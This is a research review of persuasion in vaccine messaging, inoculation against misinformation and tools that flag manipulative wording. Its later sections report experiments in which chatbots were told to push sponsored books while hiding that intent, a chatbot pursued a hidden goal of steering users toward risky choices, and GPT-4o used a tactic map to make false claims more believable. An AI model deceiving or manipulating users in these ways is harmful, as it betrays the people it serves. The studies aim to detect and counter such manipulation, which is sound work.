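The usual explanation is that frightened people can try to control either the danger or their fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* applies this idea to vaccines. People who believe the vaccine works and that they can get it may decide to have it, while those who see no way to avoid the danger may avoid the message or play down the threat. Some theories predict that frightening messages will backfire without encouraging advice, but Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition in which they did so on average. Such messages have backfired in individual experiments, however. In one on bulimia,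 a frightening message had an effect size (d) of 1.40 with encouraging advice and −0.60 without it, although each figure comes from only 22 people.

Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed a fair comparison (d = −0.05). Fear appeals had about twice the effect on one-off actions (0.43) as on repeated ones (0.21), which is encouraging for vaccination. But that difference comes from comparing separate studies, which may also have differed in other ways. Researchers checked whether the message had frightened participants in only 71 of the 248 samples.

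### Gains and losses

A gain-framed message describes the benefits of acting ("Vaccinated children are protected"), while a loss-framed one describes the costs of not acting ("Unvaccinated children are at risk"). *The relative persuasiveness of gain- and loss-framed messages for promoting vaccination* (2012) combined 32 studies with 11,814 people and found no significant difference between them. Later research gives little reason to change that conclusion:

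- *Effects of Message Framing on Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* reviewed 19 studies and found no clear effect on attitudes or intentions.
- In *The Association between Message Framing and Intention to Vaccinate*, none of four framed messages about hepatitis A raised intentions above those of people who saw no message.
- *Willingness and influencing factors of herpes zoster vaccination intention among Chinese residents* found slightly lower intentions with a loss frame, but the result varied with gender and education.

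Framing can still affect how people feel. *In COVID-19 health messaging, loss framing increases anxiety* (Dorison et al., 2022) reports an experiment in which 15,929 people in 84 countries read advice on staying at home, avoiding shops, wearing masks and isolating. Some read that following the advice could protect them and others, and some read that ignoring it could endanger them and others. The second message, the loss frame, made people more anxious but had little or no effect on their intentions, their views on policy or their interest in further information.

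Intentions averaged 6.47 out of 7, so they had little room to rise. The other outcomes had more room to rise but showed the same result. The researchers had no time to test the wording beforehand, and 27% of participants could not identify which frame they had seen. If neither frame is more persuasive, avoiding needless anxiety is a good reason to choose the gain frame.

### Stories, objections and freedom to choose

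Hughes and colleagues argue that campaigns based on emotion, identity, values or stories tend to be more broadly successful than those based on facts and logic. O'Keefe and Hoeken's averages give this little support. Messages with stories are slightly more persuasive than messages without them (0.07), while adding evidence has a larger and more consistent effect (0.23). As evidence, statistics are slightly more persuasive than stories on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

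An agency can also combine stories with statistics. *Vaccine communication* (Nan, 2026) describes an experiment in which a story combined with statistics about human papillomavirus (HPV) made people feel more at risk than either did alone. Nan also cites a meta-analysis in which stories in audio or video changed attitudes and behaviour but printed ones did not. However, O'Keefe and Hoeken found a very small advantage for printed stories (r = 0.055).

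A two-sided message mentions an objection and may or may not refute it. For example, "Some parents worry about side effects" raises an objection, and "Most are mild, such as a sore arm, and pass within days" refutes it. Research cited by Gong and colleagues found that two-sided messages do better than one-sided ones if they refute the objection and worse if they don't. O'Keefe and Hoeken's average combines both kinds, which may explain why it is close to zero.

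Telling people that they are free to choose has one of the more dependable effects in the table. Gong and colleagues explain that this makes a request feel less like a threat to people's freedom. But the statement has to be true. If a nursery refuses unvaccinated children, "the choice is entirely yours" would mislead parents about the consequences.

### Intentions and actual vaccination

People who say they will get vaccinated may forget, change their minds or be unable to get an appointment. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 studies, and only one measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus did not change how many people got the vaccine. Fear appeals may therefore make more people intend to get vaccinated without increasing the number who do.

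*Behavioral interventions for vaccination uptake* describes a randomised trial in India in which information increased vaccination. Mothers heard about the tetanus vaccine face to face, with the information framed as either gains or losses. In these two groups combined, full immunisation was 1.7 times as common as in the control group, and the two framings worked equally well. An experiment comparing only the two framings would have shown no difference and would not have measured the benefit of talking to the mothers.

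Reminders can also raise vaccination rates. Nan describes two large randomised US trials in which text messages, some with phrases such as "your dose is waiting for you", increased Covid-19 vaccination. A study of more than 680,000 people found that similar prompts modestly increased flu vaccination. Reminders can help people who already want a vaccine, while persuasion is aimed at those who don't. Neither makes up for a clinic that is too far away or closed when people are free.

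### Checking two versions before a trial

An agency could not tell whether fear makes parents more likely to book a measles vaccination just by comparing the plain and pressuring versions of the true message from the opening section. The pressuring version also adds a deadline, hints at guilt, is seven words longer and drops the offer to speak to a nurse, so an increase in bookings could have come from any of these changes.

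Gong and colleagues suggest using the Persuasion Index, which scores different kinds of appeal separately, to check texts before an experiment. The agency could first write two versions that differ in a single sentence:

| Milder version | Frightening version |
|---|---|
| Two doses of the measles vaccine prevent about 97 of every 100 cases. Measles often begins with a runny nose. Call the clinic to book a dose. | Two doses of the measles vaccine prevent about 97 of every 100 cases. Measles can cause pneumonia, which can kill. Call the clinic to book a dose. |

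The check has four steps:

1. **Score both versions.** Each has 27 words. If "kill" is on the list of severe threats, the standard formula gives the frightening version a threat score of about 0.84 and the milder one a score of 0. The score for fear will probably rise too.
2. **Look for unintended differences.** Scores for urgency, evidence and politeness should be the same. If they differ, the agency can look up the words responsible and revise the text.
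3. **Ask a few people to read the versions.** They should find one more frightening and both equally clear and believable. They may also notice that the runny nose makes measles sound trivial, in which case the trial would compare fear with reassurance. The index cannot detect that.
4. **Test the messages on parents.** The agency randomly assigns who gets which version, then compares bookings and vaccination records.

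For two messages this short, the index adds little to a careful reading. It is more useful with dozens of drafts, or when a language model writes them. A model told to make a leaflet more frightening may also add statistics, a deadline or an extra paragraph. In the climate experiment described earlier, the versions with persuasion techniques were about 50% longer than the plain ones, a difference that a simple length check would have shown. However, word lists miss implied guilt, so matching scores don't guarantee that only one appeal differs.

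The trial itself needs many people because the effects are small. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations, a common rule of thumb is:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of r = 0.10 (a d of about 0.20) requires about 400 people per group. Detecting the average difference between gain and loss frames would require more than 15,000. To detect a rise in vaccination from 40% to 43%, the agency would need about 4,300 parents per group. Scoring cues takes much less work than running trials of this size, so it makes sense to fix a flawed comparison before recruiting anyone.

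### Messages and replies written by AI

In *Utilising Large Language Models for Generating Effective Counter Arguments to Anti-Vaccine Tweets*, Dhanuka, Poddar and Ghosh (2025) guided replies using labels for the concerns in each tweet, such as side effects, drug company profits or rushed testing. GPT-4o-mini wrote two replies to each of 100 tweets, one based on the tweet alone and one with instructions to discuss the labelled concerns. Four raters, two of them hesitant about vaccines, chose the more effective reply.

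Most raters preferred the reply based on the concerns for 48 tweets and the plain reply for 27, with 26 ties (the reported counts add up to 101). The comparison was biased towards the replies based on the concerns, because raters saw the same list of concerns and judged replies partly by whether they covered it. Raters often preferred the plain reply when the labels did not fit the tweet well, so a detector's mistakes could make replies worse. The best program for identifying the concerns had a macro F1 of 0.88. Dhanuka and colleagues did not measure whether the replies changed anyone's attitudes or led anyone to get vaccinated.

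Nan reports that people rated vaccination messages by GPT-3, a model from 2020, as more effective than comparable messages from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Researchers had selected the AI messages, so the result doesn't show how people would rate unselected ones. Chatbots have answered common vaccine questions accurately and with empathy, and in some studies they raised people's intention to get vaccinated. But intentions may not lead to action. In Google DeepMind's experiment on health supplements, described earlier, talking to an AI had no detectable effect on behaviour.

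An agency considering a vaccine chatbot should compare the chatbot with its existing leaflet or a conversation with a nurse. Comparing the chatbot with no message at all could show only that some information is better than none. The agency should check the chatbot's factual claims as well as its tone, because in the political experiments described earlier, telling GPT-4o to focus on facts made its claims less accurate.

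### May a health agency use fear, guilt or social pressure?

The first argument for pressure is that it might prevent harm. Measles can spread from an unvaccinated child to babies too young for the vaccine, so the decision affects people who have no say in it. Fear can also improve someone's judgement. Under Noggle's test, an emotion is faulty if it doesn't suit the situation, so a parent who feels no concern about a dangerous disease may be misjudging it. An agency that avoids all emotional appeals could leave people less aware of the danger than they should be.

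The main objection to pressure is that it can stop people from deciding for themselves. It also affects people it cannot help, such as a parent whose child is already vaccinated or has a medical reason not to be. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes how frightened people may ignore a message or turn against the person giving it. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the CDC favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance, a US prevention group, considers them ineffective.

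Pressure could also weaken the public trust that an agency will need in the next outbreak. Nan cites research in which openness about a vaccine's drawbacks sometimes lowered acceptance temporarily but strengthened trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance did not raise acceptance and could damage trust. This is only indirect evidence about fear, because the research concerned what authorities disclosed rather than how frightening their messages were.

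Appeals to fear are easier to justify than appeals to guilt or social pressure. Fear can be a reasonable response to a real danger, and there is considerable evidence that appealing to it has some effect. Appealing to guilt is fair only if someone is doing something wrong, and an agency rarely knows why a child is unvaccinated. The parent may have been unable to get time off work. There is also less evidence on guilt, and O'Keefe and Hoeken excluded a meta-analysis of guilt appeals because it had fewer than ten results. As for social pressure, telling parents that most local children are vaccinated gives them useful information if it is true, but asking whether they want to be the odd one out only adds pressure.

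Researchers who support fear appeals usually recommend combining them with effective advice. The objections suggest further conditions:

- The danger is real, and the message does not exaggerate how likely or serious it is.
- People can take the recommended action, and the message tells them how.
- The agency is open about side effects and uncertainty.
- A gentler message would not work as well.
- The agency would be willing to explain publicly why it chose the wording.

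The message "Don't be the parent who finds out too late. Decide today, before your child pays for it" does badly on these conditions because it invents a deadline, blames parents in advance and doesn't tell them how to get the vaccine. The sentence about pneumonia does better because it states a real danger and comes with a way to prevent it. The agency would still have to test whether the pneumonia sentence works better than the milder version, and it should tell parents how rarely measles kills.

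### Why detectors flag legitimate warnings

Suppose a clinic sends this message to parents: "Three children at your child's school have measles, which can cause brain damage. If your child is unvaccinated, call us today. The vaccine can still prevent measles if given within 72 hours of contact." A detector could reasonably flag the severe threat and the pressure to decide quickly. But if the outbreak is real, the fear is justified, and the deadline comes from how the vaccine works.

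As with the carbon monoxide warning earlier, the same words would be manipulative if the danger were invented. Outside information, such as confirmed test results from the school, could let the detector tell a real warning from an invented one, but changing its threshold cannot.

Research on fear appeals makes the conflict worse, because it recommends combining a threat with something people can do about it, which in an outbreak often means acting quickly. An agency that minimized its score for fear and urgency might delete the warning and the time limit, the two things parents most need to know. Someone who knows the facts should instead check whether each flagged danger or deadline is real. Both are real in the clinic's message, so the warning should stay.

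## Showing people what a detector has found

Researchers have built tools that show the public what detectors find, partly because people notice little persuasion without help. But a parent who sees a flagged warning in a browser or chat window usually can't check it, while a clinic can compare the same warning with its own test results.

### How little people notice unaided

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested 2,012 US adults who regularly read e-books. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one to receive after the study. A randomly chosen fifth of the books counted as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

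Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, averaged across participants, with a zero for anyone who reported no bias.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
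| Chatbot listing sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book, so listing those books first made little difference, while active promotion nearly tripled the share who picked one. The score of 9.5% is low mainly because so few people suspected anything. Only 14.6% of that group reported any bias, but 68% of the books those people named were sponsored.

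The warning and labels had surprisingly little effect. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The researchers recruited the labelled group two weeks after the unlabelled one, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The detection score of 35.1% probably understates how many people saw the labels, because someone who reads an open label may not think of it as bias.

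Highlighting the chatbot's persuasive phrases might not have helped much either. Sponsored books did best when the chatbot described the other books flatly or with caveats. A tool could highlight the caveats, but a flat description has no particular phrase to highlight.

Participants didn't seem to regret their choices. When they were offered a dollar instead of the book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups didn't differ significantly. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups whose chatbot had promoted sponsored books.

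### Inoculation and its record

Inoculation teaches people to recognise a persuasion technique before they encounter it. It usually warns them that someone may try to mislead them, then shows a weakened example and explains what is wrong with it. A short video might show a seller inventing a deadline and point out that the deadline is no reason to buy. The same lesson can apply to claims on many topics, including ones that nobody has fact-checked.

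Many trials report that inoculation works. *Effectiveness of an online vaccine misinformation game for Arabic-speaking Australians* cites a meta-analysis of 15 studies on health misinformation, with 6,732 participants, in which inoculation made false claims less credible without affecting accurate ones. But the Australian trial found no clinically significant benefit from its game compared with a video about climate change. Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*, also raise serious concerns about a meta-analysis that an American Psychological Association consensus statement had cited.

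The benefits also fade. Bruns and colleagues cite meta-analytic evidence that protection tends to decay after about two weeks, and several studies in which the effect of warnings or labels weakened within one to two weeks. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, a summary of research on reminders, describes the protection as modest and short-lived without reinforcement. It adds that short videos work as well as long ones, which should make lessons easier to repeat.

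People who can name a technique in a quiz may not notice it while scrolling. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people trained to recognise emotional manipulation would spot it unprompted and disengage from the posts. The training had only a limited effect.

### Better judgement or more doubt?

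Suppose people rate how believable claims are, giving true ones 5 out of 7 and false ones 3. If training lowers these ratings to 4 and 2, people believe less misinformation but are no better at telling it from the truth. If only the rating for false claims falls, their discernment has improved. Signal detection theory is a statistical method that measures people's ability to tell true claims from false ones separately from their general readiness to call claims true. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) adds a third factor, the tendency to accept claims that fit one's existing views.

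In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used this method to reanalyse studies of inoculation games and concluded that the games made people more sceptical but no more discerning. But Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, found that both games and videos improved discrimination across 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal and notes that the earlier reanalysis covered only eight studies.

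The larger analysis deserves more weight, but it hasn't settled the dispute. *Re-examining the bad news game* retested one popular game in India and found no improvement in telling true headlines from fake ones. Researchers on both sides also have a stake in the answer. Two of Simchon's co-authors helped develop inoculation. A co-author of the study of social media feeds is known for work on a rival method, the accuracy prompt, which asks people to consider whether a claim is accurate.

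Extra doubt would be harmful. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis of how people judge news, found that people already tend to be sceptical of true news, and more so when headlines come with an image or look like social media posts.

### Mapping the strategies of misinformation

Inoculation researchers usually choose which techniques to teach. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from 214,646 claims that 236 organisations fact-checked in 51 languages between 2019 and 2024. GPT-4o listed up to five persuasive tactics in each claim, producing about 28,000 different descriptions. Two researchers merged these into 48 strategies, which they sorted into 13 groups under three headings. The table gives the share of claims that use each group of strategies, where the paper reports that share.

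| Heading | Groups |
|---|---|
| Social influence | Authority (about 65%), consistency with earlier commitments (27%), what other people do or believe (21%), shared identity, scarcity and liking (about 5% to 7% each) |
| Information manipulation | Distorting information (34%), fabricating it, hiding it |
| Emotional appeals | General emotional appeal (about 65%), fear (30%), vivid imagery, conspiracy theory |

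In all 15 languages with at least 3,000 claims, conspiracy theories appeared with fear and with fabricated information more often than expected by chance.

Like the review of health misinformation described earlier, the map doesn't show which strategies distinguish false claims from true ones, because fact-checkers rated only 4.3% of the claims true. A reader who learned only that 65% of these claims appeal to authority might start to distrust every expert.

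### Briefing language models

Guo and colleagues therefore added a reminder that a persuasion strategy "describes how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true". They tested the strategies and the reminder separately and together, first on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Answering as 50 simulated US adults, the model used a scale from 1 to 7 to rate 240 false claims and 40 true ones about events after its training data ended. The table shows the discernment gap between true and false claims after each briefing.

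| Briefing | Discernment gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.77 |
| Reminder alone | 1.00 |
| Strategies alone | 1.61 |
| Strategies and reminder (the full briefing) | 2.06 |

With the full briefing, the average rating of true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69 and that of false claims fell from 3.25 to 2.63. The gap between the two grew by 1.38 points for false claims on which the model had reported no factual basis for judging, slightly more than the 1.19 points for those where it had some general knowledge.

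Without a briefing, the model had a 68% chance of rating a random true claim above a random false one. Both briefings that included the strategies raised that chance to between 81% and 82%. So for this model, the reminder spread the ratings further apart but did not improve their order.

The reminder had a much larger effect on a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On claims it had no information about, the gap was 0.88 without a briefing and 0.44 with the strategies alone, which lowered its average rating of true claims from 5.26 to 4.82 but did not lower its rating of false ones. Adding the reminder raised the gap to 1.96. The models' version of the reminder also included advice to judge plausibility separately from style, which may account for part of the improvement.

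GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, while the researchers collected the true ones from news outlets and official sources, so the briefed models may have partly learned to recognise AI writing. The experiment doesn't show how well the briefing works on false claims written by people.

### The same briefing for people

In July 2026, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 749 US adults to the same five briefings. Those who learned the strategies also practised on three claims and got feedback. Each participant then rated 20 of the claims and said how familiar each claim's topic had been.

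On average, the full briefing widened the discernment gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points on unfamiliar topics (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) and 0.04 on familiar ones. The researchers had planned to test for this difference, and the result was clear (p = 0.0004), but the gain on unfamiliar topics could be very small, given the confidence interval.

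Belief in true claims did not fall. The average was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, including the group that learned the strategies without the reminder. The harm seen in Gemini therefore didn't appear in people, and the experiment doesn't show that people need the reminder. But the reminder is easy to include, and Guo and colleagues cite a trial in which inoculation against emotional manipulation improved people's discernment only when combined with an accuracy prompt.

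People may have gained less than GPT-4o-mini because they started out better. Without a briefing, they had a 76% chance of ranking a true claim above a false one, compared with the model's 68%. With the full briefing, people reached 80% and the model reached about the same.

There are other reasons for caution about the human results:

- About 15% of people in the two groups that learned the strategies dropped out, compared with 8% in the others, so those who stayed may have been more motivated.
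- Participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, which could have influenced their answers.
- Only 4.1% of the fully briefed group's explanations for their ratings of false claims named a strategy they had been taught. That is three times the share without a briefing, but still very low.
- Participants rated the claims straight after the briefing, so the study can't show whether the gain lasts longer than that of other inoculation.

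The same knowledge can help someone who writes misinformation. When Guo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the map, simulated readers rated its false claims at 2.94 out of 7 instead of 2.68. The full briefing lowered ratings by 0.60 points across all the false claims in this test, which more than offset the attacker's gain. However, the test included no human readers, and most real readers will never have seen the briefing. The researchers share the briefings and the attack prompts only on request.

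### Marking techniques in news articles

When a tool marks techniques as people read, they don't have to remember a lesson. *Effective Yet Ephemeral Propaganda Defense* (Hoferer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) presents a browser extension in which GPT-4o highlights uses of 14 propaganda techniques in a news article and explains each one. The extension can also search the web for background on a claim.

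The researchers assigned 506 people to five groups. Three groups read one article with some version of the tool and a second article without it. A fourth group studied a list of the techniques and then read only the second article, and a control group read it with no help. People using the tool scored higher on a questionnaire about how critically they were thinking. On the second article, without the tool, they scored no higher than the control group. A week later, 424 of the participants read a third article, and there was still no consistent difference. Hoferer and colleagues conclude that participants had used the tool as a "crutch".

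Even the benefit during use is uncertain, because the groups with the tool read a different article from the control group, and some of the difference could come from the article. On the questionnaire, people with the tool reported feeling more aware of propaganda, but they were no better at identifying propagandistic statements.

*Detecting Persuasion Techniques in Online Propaganda* (Xiao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result from a training tool. Participants saw text that an AI had identified as manipulative, along with guidance on how to analyse similar cases. They became better at identifying propaganda and its techniques, although some techniques were harder to learn than others. They learned equally well whether the researchers credited the annotations to AI or to experts. The guidance may explain why people learned from this tool and not from the browser extension,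 but the two studies differed in too many ways to be sure.

### Marking tactics in a chatbot's replies

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested disclosures inside a conversation. Their interface, DISARM, is unrelated to the DISARM framework for influence operations described earlier. Each of the 488 participants chose a topic, such as managing money, and exchanged seven to ten messages with a chatbot that had a harmful hidden goal, such as encouraging risky financial decisions.

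About half of the participants saw the disclosures, which had three parts:

1. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned that it could be manipulative, and a short tutorial explained the interface.
2. A small tag under each manipulative reply said whether the pressure was emotional, cognitive or social. Users could click to see the phrase highlighted, the tactic named and the possible hidden goal explained.
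3. A summary counted the manipulative replies and the tactics used so far.

Participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's goal without disclosures, but only 3.3 points with them, which is 78% less. Participants who saw the disclosures also rated the chatbot's intentions lower (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0) and thought its advice was more biased.

This effect is far larger than that of the "Sponsored" labels in the book study. One likely reason is that people who saw the labels learned only that a book was sponsored, while people who used the new interface were told that the chatbot was manipulative, and how and why. People may also have had less reason to resist in the book study, since a sponsored book could still be a good read.

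The result is strong evidence that accurate disclosures can help, but it doesn't show that a detector could supply them. The tags came from the chatbot's own plan, where it recorded its tactic before writing each reply. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.35 to 0.49), while an LLM classifier barely agreed with either (0.01 to 0.11). The interface might not have worked with tags that unreliable.

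The study also didn't test the parts separately, so the opening notice alone might have produced most of the effect. If it did, people without a reliable detector could get most of the benefit from a general warning. But participants who had just read that the chatbot was manipulative may have been reluctant to admit that it had changed their minds.

Few people confronted the chatbot, even with disclosures. Of the 1,927 messages they sent, 40.5% showed no resistance, 28.4% disputed the substance of the advice and only 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives. People whose messages showed less resistance tended to move further towards the chatbot's goal, although they may already have been more open to persuasion.

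### How to word an explanation

The wording of a tool's explanation can also affect whether it helps. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge 40 factual claims, with the option of asking for advice. The researchers wrote the advice in eight styles, including a direct statement of the evidence, a step-by-step explanation, Socratic questions and deliberate absurdities.

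Overall, accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. Step-by-step explanations raised accuracy by about 22 points. Socratic questions didn't improve it and took 18 seconds longer per claim than direct statements. The style participants liked best, which added loosely related context, did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants' confidence rose with all eight styles, including those that didn't help.

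Absurd advice, such as describing the noble gases as generous members of high society, raised accuracy by about 18 points. But 26 of the 40 claims were false, so answering "false" every time would have scored 65%, and anything that made people more suspicious would have raised their scores. Each style also appeared with only five claims, so the differences between styles may partly reflect which claims each was paired with. None of the advice marked persuasion techniques, but the results suggest that a tool should explain a flag in plain steps instead of asking the reader to work it out.

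### Wrong flags and too much trust

Most flags on ordinary text may be wrong, because manipulation is rare. Using language models as detectors may make this worse. *Council of LLMs* tested them on news articles and journalists' posts, and found that they generally catch most propaganda but have lower precision. A professional reviewer can look into a wrong flag and discard it, while an ordinary reader may just trust the article less.

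A parent who sees a flag on the true but pressuring vaccination message, and none on the false but plainly worded one, could easily conclude that the accurate figure is doubtful and the invented link with autism is true. A tool should therefore display a note next to each flag explaining that it concerns the wording, and make clear that the lack of a flag does not mean the text has been fact-checked.

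In the study of the chatbot interface, the disclosures made participants less willing to act on what the chatbot said, which is a benefit only when the advice is bad. The chatbot was manipulative in both groups, so the study couldn't measure the harm from mistaken tags. A fuller test would add an honest chatbot, with and without mistaken tags. If the tags also made people reject the honest chatbot's advice, the interface would be causing distrust as well as protecting people.

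The opposite danger is that people trust the tool too much. In the training study, people learned as readily from labels credited to AI as from labels credited to experts, which is good only if the labels are right. Users of the browser extension felt more aware without becoming more accurate, and advice about factual claims raised people's confidence even when it didn't improve their judgement. Designers should therefore measure users' accuracy rather than rely on how helpful users find a tool.

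### Warning fatigue

People stop noticing warnings that appear too often. Before the main study, Smith and colleagues interviewed 12 people about an earlier version of their interface. These users rarely opened a panel that listed every tactic, and some found the amount of information overwhelming. They preferred short tags with details on request, so the final version interrupts users only once.

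The main study lasted a single session, so it doesn't show whether people would still read the tags after a month. Showing only the flags with the highest confidence scores would reduce interruptions and false alarms, but the tool would miss more manipulation. That trade-off is probably worth it for a casual reader, who may switch off a tool that is often wrong. A reader investigating one suspicious article might prefer to see every flag.

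Smith and colleagues also warn that a protective interface could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot. If the manipulation is serious or persistent, the better advice may be to leave the conversation.

### Who chooses the labels

Detectors depend on people's judgments about what counts as a tactic and which sources to trust. The browser extension's background search excludes websites rated "questionable" by Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets. The misinformation map depends on which claims fact-checkers chose to examine and how two researchers grouped the results. These choices may be reasonable, but readers should be able to see them and dispute them. Xiao and colleagues found that some people judged texts partly by their own ideology, so readers may accept flags on opponents' articles and dismiss flags on articles they agree with. Applying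 the same labels to all sides, with published definitions and examples, would at least let readers check for bias.

With chatbots, the main problem is getting access to their instructions and finding out which products are sponsored. The company knows both, so it could provide the most accurate disclosures, but a company that earns money by steering users has little reason to expose its methods. An independent tool has no such conflict, but it usually has only the text of the conversation, from which the classifier in the DISARM study could barely identify tactics. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* suggests independent audits of chatbots' instructions and behaviour, or separating product recommendations from commercial goals. An auditor who can read the instructions could find a hidden sales target without inferring it from the chatbot's wording.
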